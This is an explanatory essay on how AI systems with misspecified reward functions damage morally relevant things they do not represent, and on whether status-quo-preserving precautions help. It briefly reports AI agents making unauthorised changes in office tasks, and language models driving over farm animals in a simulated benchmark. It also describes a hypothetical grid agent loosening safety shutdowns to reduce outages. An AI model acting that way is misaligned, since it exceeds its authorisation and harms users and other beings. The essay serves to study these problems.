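# Preserving the status quo as protection for moral considerations an AI system cannot represent

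## What does it mean for a learning system to leave out something that matters morally?

Many AI systems choose what to do by scoring possible outcomes. A designer writes the scoring rule, or the system learns it from what people do, and the system then searches for the course of action with the highest score. Anything the rule leaves out has no influence on the choice, however much it matters. Many of the precautions AI safety researchers have proposed against this keep the system away from large or unfamiliar changes, on the assumption that a world left mostly as it was will still contain the good things the rule omits. How well a precaution can protect something depends on how it came to be left out of the rule.

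### States, features and rewards

Most of this research uses a model known as the Markov decision process. It consists of *states* (complete descriptions of a situation at one moment), *actions*, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and the system looks for the behaviour that collects the highest total. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, add a simplification that is common in the field. The reward depends only on a list of *features*, which are measured properties of the situation such as "standing on grass", and each feature has a *weight* for how good or bad it is:

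R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s, and w₁ is its weight. To score a whole plan, we add up each feature over the states in the plan and apply the same weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still uses this form for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug, with features such as the distance from the mug to a laptop.

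The *proxy reward* is the reward function that a designer writes down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast it with the *true reward*, by which they mean what the designer wants. For moral purposes, the true reward has to be broader and score everything that matters, including things the designer never cared about.

Nobody can hand the true reward to a system, but the system can treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate set of weights, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*:

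P(w | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | w) × P(w)

A candidate gains probability if it would have made the evidence likely. The evidence might be a demonstration, a correction, an answer to a question or, in inverse reward design, the proxy reward.

### A pond on an egg farm

Suppose a system manages a farm using a reward function with two features, eggs sold and cost. It can drain a pond to make room for more hens. Draining the pond brings 10 units of egg sales at a cost of 5, while leaving it brings 6 at a cost of 2. With a weight of +1 on eggs and −1 on cost, draining scores 5 and leaving scores 4. Draining also kills the frogs, insects and fish in the pond, a harm of 20 on the same scale, so the true reward is −15 for draining and 4 for leaving. Pond life is an *omitted feature* because it matters morally but no reward function the system considers gives it any weight.

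Making the system less confident would not necessarily help. It could, for example, assign equal probability to three possible weights for cost.

| Weight on cost | Drain the pond | Leave the pond |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 6 | 4.4 |
| −1 | 5 | 4 |
| −1.2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |
| Worst case | 4 | 3.6 |
| True reward | −15 | 4 |

Averaging gives the same answer as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximising expected reward over a set of candidates is always equivalent to planning with their mean, so the system plans as if it had no uncertainty. They prefer *risk-averse planning*. In their version, the system scores each plan under the candidate least favourable to it, then picks the plan with the highest score. Here the system still drains the pond, and adjusting the three weights won't change that as long as every candidate favours draining. Under the candidate that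 gives draining its lowest score, leaving the pond scores lower still, so the worst score for leaving must be below the worst score for draining.

Another kind of risk aversion penalises plans whose value varies a lot between candidates. If the system subtracts the gap between the best and worst scores from the average, draining gets 5 − 2 = 3 and leaving gets 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, so it leaves the pond alone. It does this because the weight on cost is uncertain and draining costs more. It would make the same choice if the harm were 20,000 or if the pond were lifeless. If keeping the pond were the more expensive option, the same rule would push towards draining.

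More evidence does not fix the problem either, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses already being considered. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether any hypothesis under consideration is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise do not expect their own method to perform well unless the prior covers a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

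*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect a system to damage omitted features systematically, rather than occasionally and by accident. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, the proxy reward includes only J of them, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute and raise the proxy score, so the state could not be final.

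Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement. Overall value rises at first and then falls below where it began, and the same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward. The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for resources, so it does not predict harm to a pond that is in nobody's way. The model also assumes that the person values all L attributes, which leaves out a worse case. The interests of an *excluded being*, one whose interests matter morally but were ignored by whoever shaped the reward, may not be among the L.

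### Unknown weight, visible trace, no trace

Pond life can be missing from the farm system's reasoning in ways that call for different remedies.

In the mildest case, the system has the relevant feature but doesn't know its weight. Suppose the system has a third feature, pond animals killed, and the candidate reward functions disagree about its weight. If one of them counts the loss as the full 20, the worst score for draining falls from 4 to −16, and a worst-case planner leaves the pond alone. Uncertainty protects the pond here because some candidate reward function penalizes draining it. The best-known example in inverse reward design has this form. A robot has an indicator for lava, but its designer never encountered lava while choosing the weights.

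Merker and colleagues show that a system can also narrow down an unknown weight by asking. Their robot works out which features a person's demonstrations taught badly, discards what it had inferred about their weights, and then asks about pairs of movements that differ only in those features. In simulation, this recovered 13% more reward than the standard method after five questions, and it also helped in a study with 12 participants. But the robot only asks about features on a list it is given. The method also uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task, and keeps their weights near zero. In the experiments, these were features such as the distance to an apple or a bowl. Frogs are as irrelevant to selling eggs as an apple is to carrying coffee, so such a filter could in practice leave out a feature that is on the list. Some researchers treat the list itself as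 part of the problem. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), for example, covers choosing features as well as learning their weights.

A feature missing from the list can still affect the behaviour the system observes. For example, the farmer might dig a long ditch around the pond when a short one through it would be cheaper, a choice that neither eggs nor cost explains. Bobu and colleagues measure this kind of misfit. Their robot estimates the person's weights together with β, which measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the best explanation available. At β = 0 the behaviour looks random, and at high values it looks nearly optimal. In one test the robot knew three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. The researchers then gave it a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping a cup away from a person's body, which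 none of those features captured. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β, which is a usable sign that something is missing.

What happens next depends on the designer. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification, but also that an assistive robot could reasonably dismiss a correction it cannot explain and carry on. On the farm, a system following the second policy would treat the ditch as noise and drain the pond. The sign can also fail to appear, because the listed features may explain a person's behaviour fairly well even when the person wants something outside the list. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the set of candidates grows richer. Even a clear misfit does not identify the missing feature. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version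 of this work, the same group said that the robot would ideally identify the feature, but warned that a single correction provides very little information.

The hardest case is when something that matters morally leaves no trace in what the system observes. Two farms could have the same ledgers, the same camera footage and farmers who behave the same way, yet one has a pond full of life under its murky surface and the other has a dead pond. Any rule that chooses actions from observations must treat the two ponds alike, so a system can spare the living pond only by sparing the dead one too, which gives up the benefit of draining the dead one. If a fraction p of such ponds are alive, draining is worth 5 − 20p on average and leaving is worth 4, so leaving is better once more than one pond in twenty is alive. This calculation assumes that leaving things alone does no hidden harm, which is false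 on a farm that keeps its hens in cages.

Better sensors would not always help. A camera might record every frog and still supply no evidence that frogs *matter*, if nobody whose behaviour the system learns from has ever acted differently because of them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for inferring preferences from the marks people have left on their surroundings, and gives an example of the same gap. The method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen is there in spite of what they do. Most excluded beings are probably in the same position as the frogs, with no evidence in human behaviour that they matter.

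### The frame problem and the study of side effects

AI researchers met a version of this difficulty long before anyone trained a system on human preferences. The *frame problem*, which dates from 1969, arose in attempts to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, one for an object's colour after painting and one for its position after moving. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour. The obvious fix is to add a rule for each property an action does not affect. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules, or close to 10,000 for a world with 50 actions and 200 properties.

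Logicians instead wanted to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This "common sense law of inertia" was awkward to formalise, but the technical problem is now more or less solved.

Shah and colleagues apply the idea to rewards, which tend to specify the task and omit the *frame properties*, the things that should stay as they are. In a logic with inertia, a property stays the same unless a rule mentions it, but a reward function doesn't protect properties it gives no weight, so the system will change them for the smallest gain elsewhere. Much of the work on side effects amounts to a search for a way to make rewards keep unmentioned properties unchanged by default.

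The philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection to inertia also applies here. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning the fridge off then changes an astronomical number of things, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Whether a change counts as small depends on which properties one lists. For example, draining a pond counts as a small change if the list includes fields and buildings but leaves out tadpoles.

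*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made side effects a named problem in AI safety by listing "avoiding negative side effects" as one of five practical research problems. Its example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but there are too many other "vases", such as electrical sockets and walls, to penalise one by one. The paper argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats the rest as if it did not matter, and a footnote links this point to the frame problem. The paper treats side effects as a single research topic because they are similar across different tasks, so one remedy might work for many. It also regards side effects as a proxy for harm to the interests of others, which is its real concern, so a side effect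 that everyone likes does not need to be avoided.

The first experiments used small simulated grids, but the problem now appears in ordinary office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorised. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the more serious cases among coding agents "harmful success".

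These benchmarks count harm to users and their data. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested harm to animals by putting language models in charge of tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little fuel. When the briefing listed only crops and teamwork as scoring criteria, all six models with reasoning switched on killed more than 84% of the animals they met. When a second briefing added the model's morality as a criterion, without defining it, five of the six killed fewer than 6%. The prompt named the animal in both versions, so under the first briefing the models had information about the animal but gave it almost no weight.

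## Why would avoiding large changes protect what a system cannot represent?

A rule against large changes could save the pond on the egg farm without any information about frogs. Draining the pond would lower the water, dry out the soil and alter the map of the farm, so a system that avoids changes of that size would leave the pond alone, and the frogs with it. This reasoning rests on four premises:

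1. The present state is already fairly good for the omitted features.
2. Unfamiliar changes tend to make it worse.
3. Changes in the omitted features show up in something the system measures.
4. The improvements the system gives up are worth less than the damage it avoids.

The pond example meets all four conditions. The pond is full of life, draining it would kill that life, a water gauge would detect the draining, and the system gives up one unit of reward (4 instead of 5) to avoid a harm of 20.

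### Reasons to believe the premises

Amodei and colleagues write that the environment is "already pretty good according to our preferences", so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Their reason is that the status quo may reflect human preferences. This is a good reason to think a vase is where its owner wants it, but a weaker reason to think an untended pond is as people want it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) identifies a similar assumption in Shah and colleagues' method, that people have typically already optimised their environment for themselves.

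*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises these ideas mathematically by comparing two kinds of ignorance. *Contemporary value* is the best expected result of behaviour chosen with no information about the environment or what the designer wants. *Primordial value* is the best expected result of skilfully maximising a reward function that contains no such information. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent version that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world, which may end up looking nothing like it does now.

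This corrects the claim about random change. Random behaviour is mostly safe, because it takes competence to move the world very far. The danger is reaching a distant state that nobody chose for its value. Marklund and colleagues also describe a coding agent that manages a power grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as well as it does now. If it minimises outages, it may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, since those shutdowns cause most of the outages. But Marklund and colleagues assume the large gap between contemporary and primordial value, and they measure both by the designer's preferences, so their theorems don't show that the present is good for anyone else.

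A system also has to detect a change before it can avoid it. Amodei and colleagues point out that an environment with a spinning fan can count as constant or constantly changing, depending on how the system represents it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* notes that a system's representation may contain only the features relevant to its task.

One response is to look for indirect signs of harm. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a system avoided many side effects when it preserved its ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the rationale that an action with large effects on many auxiliary objectives probably has a large effect on the true objective too. This seems reasonable for draining a pond, which affects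 many things one might want to do there. It is less reassuring for a colourless poison that kills the same frogs but leaves the water level and soil unchanged.

The remaining premise is that the damage avoided outweighs the improvements lost. One argument for this is that designers can often make a missed improvement later but may not be able to undo damage. Along these lines, Turner and colleagues argue that designers can still correct a badly specified reward if the system avoids side effects that reduce value for the true task. But whoever needed the improvement has to go without it in the meantime. Some penalties also treat good and bad side effects alike, so the system gives up improvements that would have harmed nobody.

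### A world with limited resources

Some of this follows mathematically in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where the proxy covers only J of the L attributes a person cares about. Write a state of the world as s = (s₁, …, s_L). The person's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of each is always better. Two limits determine which states are possible:

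C(s) ≤ 0, and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every attribute i

C measures resource use. It also increases with every attribute, so once all the resources are in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The number bᵢ is the lowest value attribute i can take.

The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot moves the world from its starting state through other possible states and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible. The model does not specify the route the robot takes, so the main results do not depend on the optimisation method.

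Theorem 1 is the earlier result that if the robot settles on a final state s\*, every omitted attribute k ends at its minimum, s\*ₖ = bₖ. This supports the premise that change tends to harm omitted attributes within the model, but rewarded and omitted attributes sometimes increase together outside it. For example, a farm that needed its pond for the hens' drinking water might preserve the frogs by accident.

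Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that minimising the omitted attributes may not even make the final state suboptimal, for instance if those attributes matter little. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. It requires that, for every level of value u, however low, the set of states that are within the resource constraint and worth at least u is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. This set ignores the lower bounds on attributes. Roughly, states far enough away in any direction must either exceed the resource constraint or be worth less than u. If this holds for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails for some u, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this result does not hold.

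Diminishing returns are enough to make the sets compact, given some technical conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of resource:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, then piling resources into a few attributes must eventually cost more than it gains.

Neth (2026) raises two objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The theorem shows harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in practice that attribute's lower bound may prevent this. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, but optimising a proxy can plainly go wrong under those functions too.

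Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimisation leaves the world worse than it is today. Neth compares the idea to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before learning why someone put it up.

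Actual Balance is a precise version of the premise that the present is fairly good. It requires only that the present be better than every possible state in which the omitted feature is at its minimum, so the present could meet it without being good in any ordinary sense. Whether the condition holds depends on what the world is like, so no theorem about proxies can settle it.

### A recommendation system with four attributes

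Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender shows what holding attributes fixed can achieve. The states below list the recommender's four attributes in the order revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The starting points and arithmetic that follow are not from the paper, and they assume no attribute can fall below zero.

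Suppose the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). The squares add up to exactly 100, so all the resources are in use, and the state is worth 16. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, weighted equally. If the system wastes nothing and treats each pair evenly, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
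| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Sensitivity explains the turning point. In this example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources towards the rewarded pair helps. At the optimum, (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and every further shift in that direction does harm. The harm is greatest at the very end, when the system gives up the last 2 units of diversity and well-being for about 0.14 units of proxy score.

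The example does not satisfy Actual Balance. If only diversity fell to zero, the other three attributes could reach 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3, which is more than the starting value of 16. Optimisation still ends below 16 because it sends both omitted attributes to zero, and no such state is worth more than 14.1. Actual Balance is therefore stronger than necessary.

Now suppose the system must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Proposition 2 concerns a proxy that matches the person's utility with the omitted attributes fixed at those values:

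Ũ(rewarded attributes) = U(rewarded attributes, omitted attributes at their starting values)

As long as the omitted attributes don't change, the proxy and utility functions are equal by substitution, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resource, and the remaining 2 allow at most (1, 1) for revenue and engagement. The platform therefore stays where it is, and its utility stays at 16, avoiding the fall to 14.1 but also missing the rise to 20.

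The comparison casts doubt on the premise that lost improvements are worth less than avoided damage. Holding the attributes fixed prevents a loss of 1.9 but gives up a possible gain of 4. If someone could stop the system at the right moment, the restriction would not be worthwhile. But that requires knowing whether total value is rising or falling, which, as Neth points out, is difficult when value depends on things nobody can measure or when the effects are delayed. And if diversity and well-being could fall far below zero, as Theorem 2 allows, preventing the loss might be worth far more than 4.

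Marklund and colleagues prove that some limited amount of optimisation can beat the status quo. Their system keeps close to a *reference policy*, a familiar pattern of behaviour, which in their case consists of the best choices available without information. It maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the reference policy)

where λ sets the strength of the optimisation. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some value of λ give an expected result above contemporary value, provided that some of the reference choices can turn out better than others. The theorem establishes that such a λ exists without telling the designers how to find it.

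Holding things fixed works much better when there are spare resources. The state (4, 4, 4, 4) is also worth 16 but uses only 64 of the 100 units. Starting there, a system that holds diversity and well-being at 4 can raise revenue and engagement to 5.83 each, for a total of 19.7. Without the restriction it would again end at 14.1.

Proposition 2 also requires the proxy to have the right trade-offs among the attributes it includes. Suppose the designers of the platform at (1, 1, 7, 7) mistakenly weight revenue nine times as heavily as engagement. Even with the other two attributes fixed, the system raises revenue to about 1.41 and cuts engagement to about 0.16, and the total drops to 15.6.

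Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study this kind of error when a proxy includes every attribute. They prove that, if the set of possible states is bounded, any state where no attribute can rise without another falling maximizes some proxy that increases with every attribute. In their example, a restaurant system values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but maximizing one such proxy sacrifices satisfaction completely. They do not estimate how often training would produce such a proxy, so the result shows only that this can happen.

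### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recover the missed gain by letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. In Proposition 5, each new proxy covers only the attributes that are most and least sensitive at that moment, and the robot holds the rest fixed. This process converges to a state that is best for the person if the compactness condition from Theorem 2 holds, the functions are smooth, the utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex.

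From (1, 1, 7, 7), two rounds are enough to reach (5, 5, 5, 5). At the start, revenue and engagement tie for most sensitive, and diversity and well-being tie for least. The person could begin with revenue and diversity, which share 50 units of resource and have the highest combined value at 5 each. That gives (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. Engagement is now the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, and setting both to 5 raises the total to 20.

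The process reaches the optimum by reducing diversity and well-being from 7 to 5, which a permanent freeze would forbid. It protects them from the robot while letting a person who understands their value trade some of them away. But that person would need so much information that they would have little use for a proxy. Neth objects that the procedure requires measuring every attribute at some point, as well as its sensitivity, which requires measuring true utility.

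### Holding still what nobody has listed

Even the simpler guarantee in Proposition 2 has a practical gap, because the robot must keep constant the attributes that nobody told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge the difficulty of avoiding impact on "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Their model shows what would follow if a robot could do this, but it gives the robot no way to tell that diversity had fallen from 7 to 6. The premise that changes in omitted attributes show up in some measurement has to come from elsewhere.

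The guarantee also does not protect an excluded being whose interests are not among the L attributes. In the platform example, the starting state is (4, 4, 4, 4), with 36 units of apparently spare resources. Suppose those units actually sustain a fifth attribute, the welfare of the animals that people film for the platform's videos, at a level of 6. The designers place no value on this attribute, but if it counts equally with the others, the starting state is worth 22 rather than 16.

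A system that holds diversity and well-being fixed will now spend the 36 units on revenue and engagement, because resources that keep an excluded being alive look unused in the designers' accounts. The total that the designers care about rises from 16 to 19.7, as Proposition 2 guarantees. The animals' welfare falls from 6 to 0, so the full total drops from 22 to 19.7. Updating the proxy would not help, since the best state for the designers is (5, 5, 5, 5), which leaves nothing for the animals.

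The animals would have been safer with a cruder system that tried to keep everything the same, including things no one had asked it to value. Impact penalties approximate this by subtracting an amount from the system's reward based on the distance between the current state and a baseline, as in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Such a penalty could protect the animals if the state it compares includes their welfare or something closely tied to it. It would do so only because their welfare started at 6. If the platform's videos had already depended on mistreating them, the same penalty would discourage the system from making their lives better.

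## How does inverse reward design make a machine cautious about unfamiliar situations?

Inverse reward design is more selective than an impact penalty, which discourages large changes of every kind. It discourages behaviour whose value depends on things the designer's tests never covered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce it with the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to travel over lawns and dirt paths to a target. She writes a proxy reward that favours quick routes and discourages grass, and it works on the maps she has in mind. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it maximises the proxy literally, because the proxy has no penalty for lava.

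The remedy is to treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward. Alice's weights show what behaviour she wanted on maps of grass and dirt. A proxy that also penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so the system should consider it just as likely to be what she meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

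### From a written reward to a posterior

The method needs a model of how designers choose proxies. It assumes that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment. Write w̃ for the proxy's weights and w for a candidate set of true weights. Let φ̃ stand for the feature totals that the designer expects from a robot that plans with w̃ on the training map. Then

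P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

The product w·φ̃ is what the resulting behaviour would be worth if w were the true weights. As in the work of Bobu and colleagues, β measures how close a person's choices are to optimal, so here it describes the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Z(w) is a *normalising constant*, which makes the probabilities of all the proxies Alice could have written add up to one. To calculate it, we use w to score the behaviour that each possible proxy would produce, then add up the exponentials of those scores.

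Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. One takes 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, and the other takes 6 steps on dirt. Each step costs 1, and the true weight on a grass cell is equally likely to be 0 or −3. Alice can write a grass weight of either 0 or −2. She writes −2, and the robot takes the dirt route. If β = 1 and the robot always follows the route its proxy scores highest, the calculation looks like this:

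| True grass weight | Value of grass route | Value of dirt route | Chance Alice writes −2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| −3 | −10 | −6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Z(w) separates the two candidates, because the dirt route is worth −6 under both and the numerator is therefore the same. If grass were harmless, a better route would have been available, and Alice would probably have written a proxy that led to it. The exact figure of −2 doesn't matter, since any proxy that sent the robot along the dirt route would count as the same evidence, and −2 isn't one of the candidates for the true weight. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later version that questions the designer, also notes that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of possible proxies.

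With only two possible proxies, Z(w) is easy to calculate. Real weights can take infinitely many values, and finding the behaviour that each proxy produces means solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use two approximations. In one, the system samples a limited number of proxies, plans with each and adds up the results. It helped to include the behaviour that would be best under w itself. The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over every route ξ the robot could take:

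Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

This turns the problem into *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The system calculates as if it had watched β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃. In the grass example, this gives the same posterior as the exact calculation. Both approximations still require a lot of planning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as an obstacle to using the method in complex environments.

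### A terrain missing from training

No route on Alice's map crosses lava, so the lava total is zero in φ̃ and in every behaviour that contributes to Z(w). The lava weight therefore always multiplies zero and has no effect on the fraction. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, whatever number Alice wrote for lava.

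Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount of a feature to every training route leaves the posterior unchanged. If every route on Alice's map crossed exactly one lava cell, her proxy would still carry no information about lava. The system learns about a feature from training only when the robot's choices could have changed the amount of that feature.

Suppose the robot has to choose between two routes on a new map. One takes six steps and crosses a single cell of unknown terrain, and the other takes eight steps over familiar ground. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The weight on the unknown cell may be −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability.

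| Weight on unknown cell | Six-step route | Eight-step route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −8 |
| 0 | −6 | −8 |
| +10 | 4 | −8 |
| Average | −6 | −8 |
| Worst case | −16 | −8 |

A robot that averages over the possibilities takes the short route, while one that plans for the worst case takes the long one. The detour saves 8 if the cell is lava, wastes 2 if it is harmless, and forfeits 12 if it contains gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids a pot of gold as readily as lava.

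By the system's own probabilities, caution lowers the reward by 2 on average. The detour would have the higher expected reward only if −10 were more likely than +10 by over 20 percentage points. That condition is a numerical version of the premise that unfamiliar changes tend to make things worse. The training data don't support the premise, so it has to come from the prior or from the decision to plan for the worst.

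As with the pond, the system is cautious only if at least one candidate reward penalises the unfamiliar option. If the candidate rewards for the unknown cell were 0, +5 and +10, the robot would cross. A peer reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior. This question matters most for unfamiliar terrain, where the system has only the prior to rely on.

### The choice of reference point

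Another problem with worst-case planning, which averaging avoids, is that the robot's choice can depend on where the designer sets the zero of a scale. Suppose a robot must choose between a room with a temperature reading of 1 and a room with a reading of 3, and it doesn't know whether warmth is good (a weight of +1) or bad (−1). The worst scores are −1 and −3, so it picks the cooler room. If the designer had set zero at the warmer room's temperature, the readings and the worst scores would both be −2 and 0, and the robot would pick the warmer room. Averaging would give a tie on either scale.

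Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, so under each candidate reward function, the system should subtract the value of some reference from the value of the plan. They tried three references: the starting state, the feature totals from training, and the other routes available on the map. For the third, the system subtracts the logarithm of Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)), which is close to the value of the best available route.

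The choice can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot can take either of the two routes above or stay where it is without penalty, and the target's value is also uncertain and may be 5 or 12. In training, the robot reached the target in seven steps and met no unknown terrain. The table shows each plan's worst score across all six combinations of weights, rounded to the nearest whole number.

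| Reference point | Six-step route | Eight-step route | Stay put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −11 | −3 | 0 | Stay put |
| Training totals | −9 | −1 | −5 | Eight-step route |
| Other routes | −11 | −12 | −16 | Six-step route |

When the starting state is the reference, staying put scores zero under every candidate reward function, so the robot moves only if a plan scores above zero under all of them. The eight-step route fails this test because it would score -3 if the target were worth only 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this default desirable when the system knows little about the value of its options. But the starting state scores zero however bad it is, and a change can be blocked if just one candidate scores it below zero.

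With training totals as the reference, the robot defaults to doing something similar to what worked before. The eight-step route is one step longer than the training route, so it scores −1 whatever the target is worth. Staying put could now score −5, because the robot would not reach a target worth 12.

When each route is compared with the other routes, a missed opportunity counts as a loss. If the unknown cell holds gold, the eight-step route falls 12 short of the best available plan. The six-step route falls at most 11 short, which happens if the cell is lava and the target is worth 5. The robot therefore crosses the unknown cell, so uncertainty and worst-case planning together are not enough to make a system avoid the unfamiliar.

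In preliminary tests, training totals worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best reference to vary by situation.

The results depended even more on whether the system looked for the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two cells, each with a different unknown terrain. One candidate gives the terrains weights of +10 and −10, and another gives them −10 and +10. Over the whole route, the weights add up to 0 under both candidates. In the stepwise version, each cell gets its own worst weight, for a total of −20. The stepwise version was much more reliable in the tests, probably because the system had only a limited sample of candidates. A whole-route calculation needs one sampled candidate that penalises every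 unfamiliar terrain, while a stepwise calculation can use a different candidate for each.

### Lavaland

The main experiments used Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared both approximations of inverse reward design with a robot that followed the proxy literally.

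In two of the four conditions, the robot had ready-made indicators of terrain. One condition included an indicator for lava, which was never active in training. The other used two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as a target. A proxy that relied on the wrong sensor could lead a literal robot into lava. Many ways of weighting the two sensors would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors identified as a target. Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava in both conditions.

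The other two conditions replaced the indicators with 50 numbers per cell, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The intended reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with no value for lava. In the raw-observation condition, the proxy was a linear reward fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The results were similar to those with indicators, although the robot had no feature for lava. Many sets of 50 weights lead to the same behaviour on dirt, grass and target cells but assign different rewards to lava, some of them strongly negative.

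In the classifier condition, a program first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy rewarded the labels. This was much harder for all the robots, including the literal one. The program had no label for lava, so it had to give each lava cell one of those three labels. If it labels a lava cell as a target 10% of the time, a map with five lava cells has a 41% chance of at least one false target.

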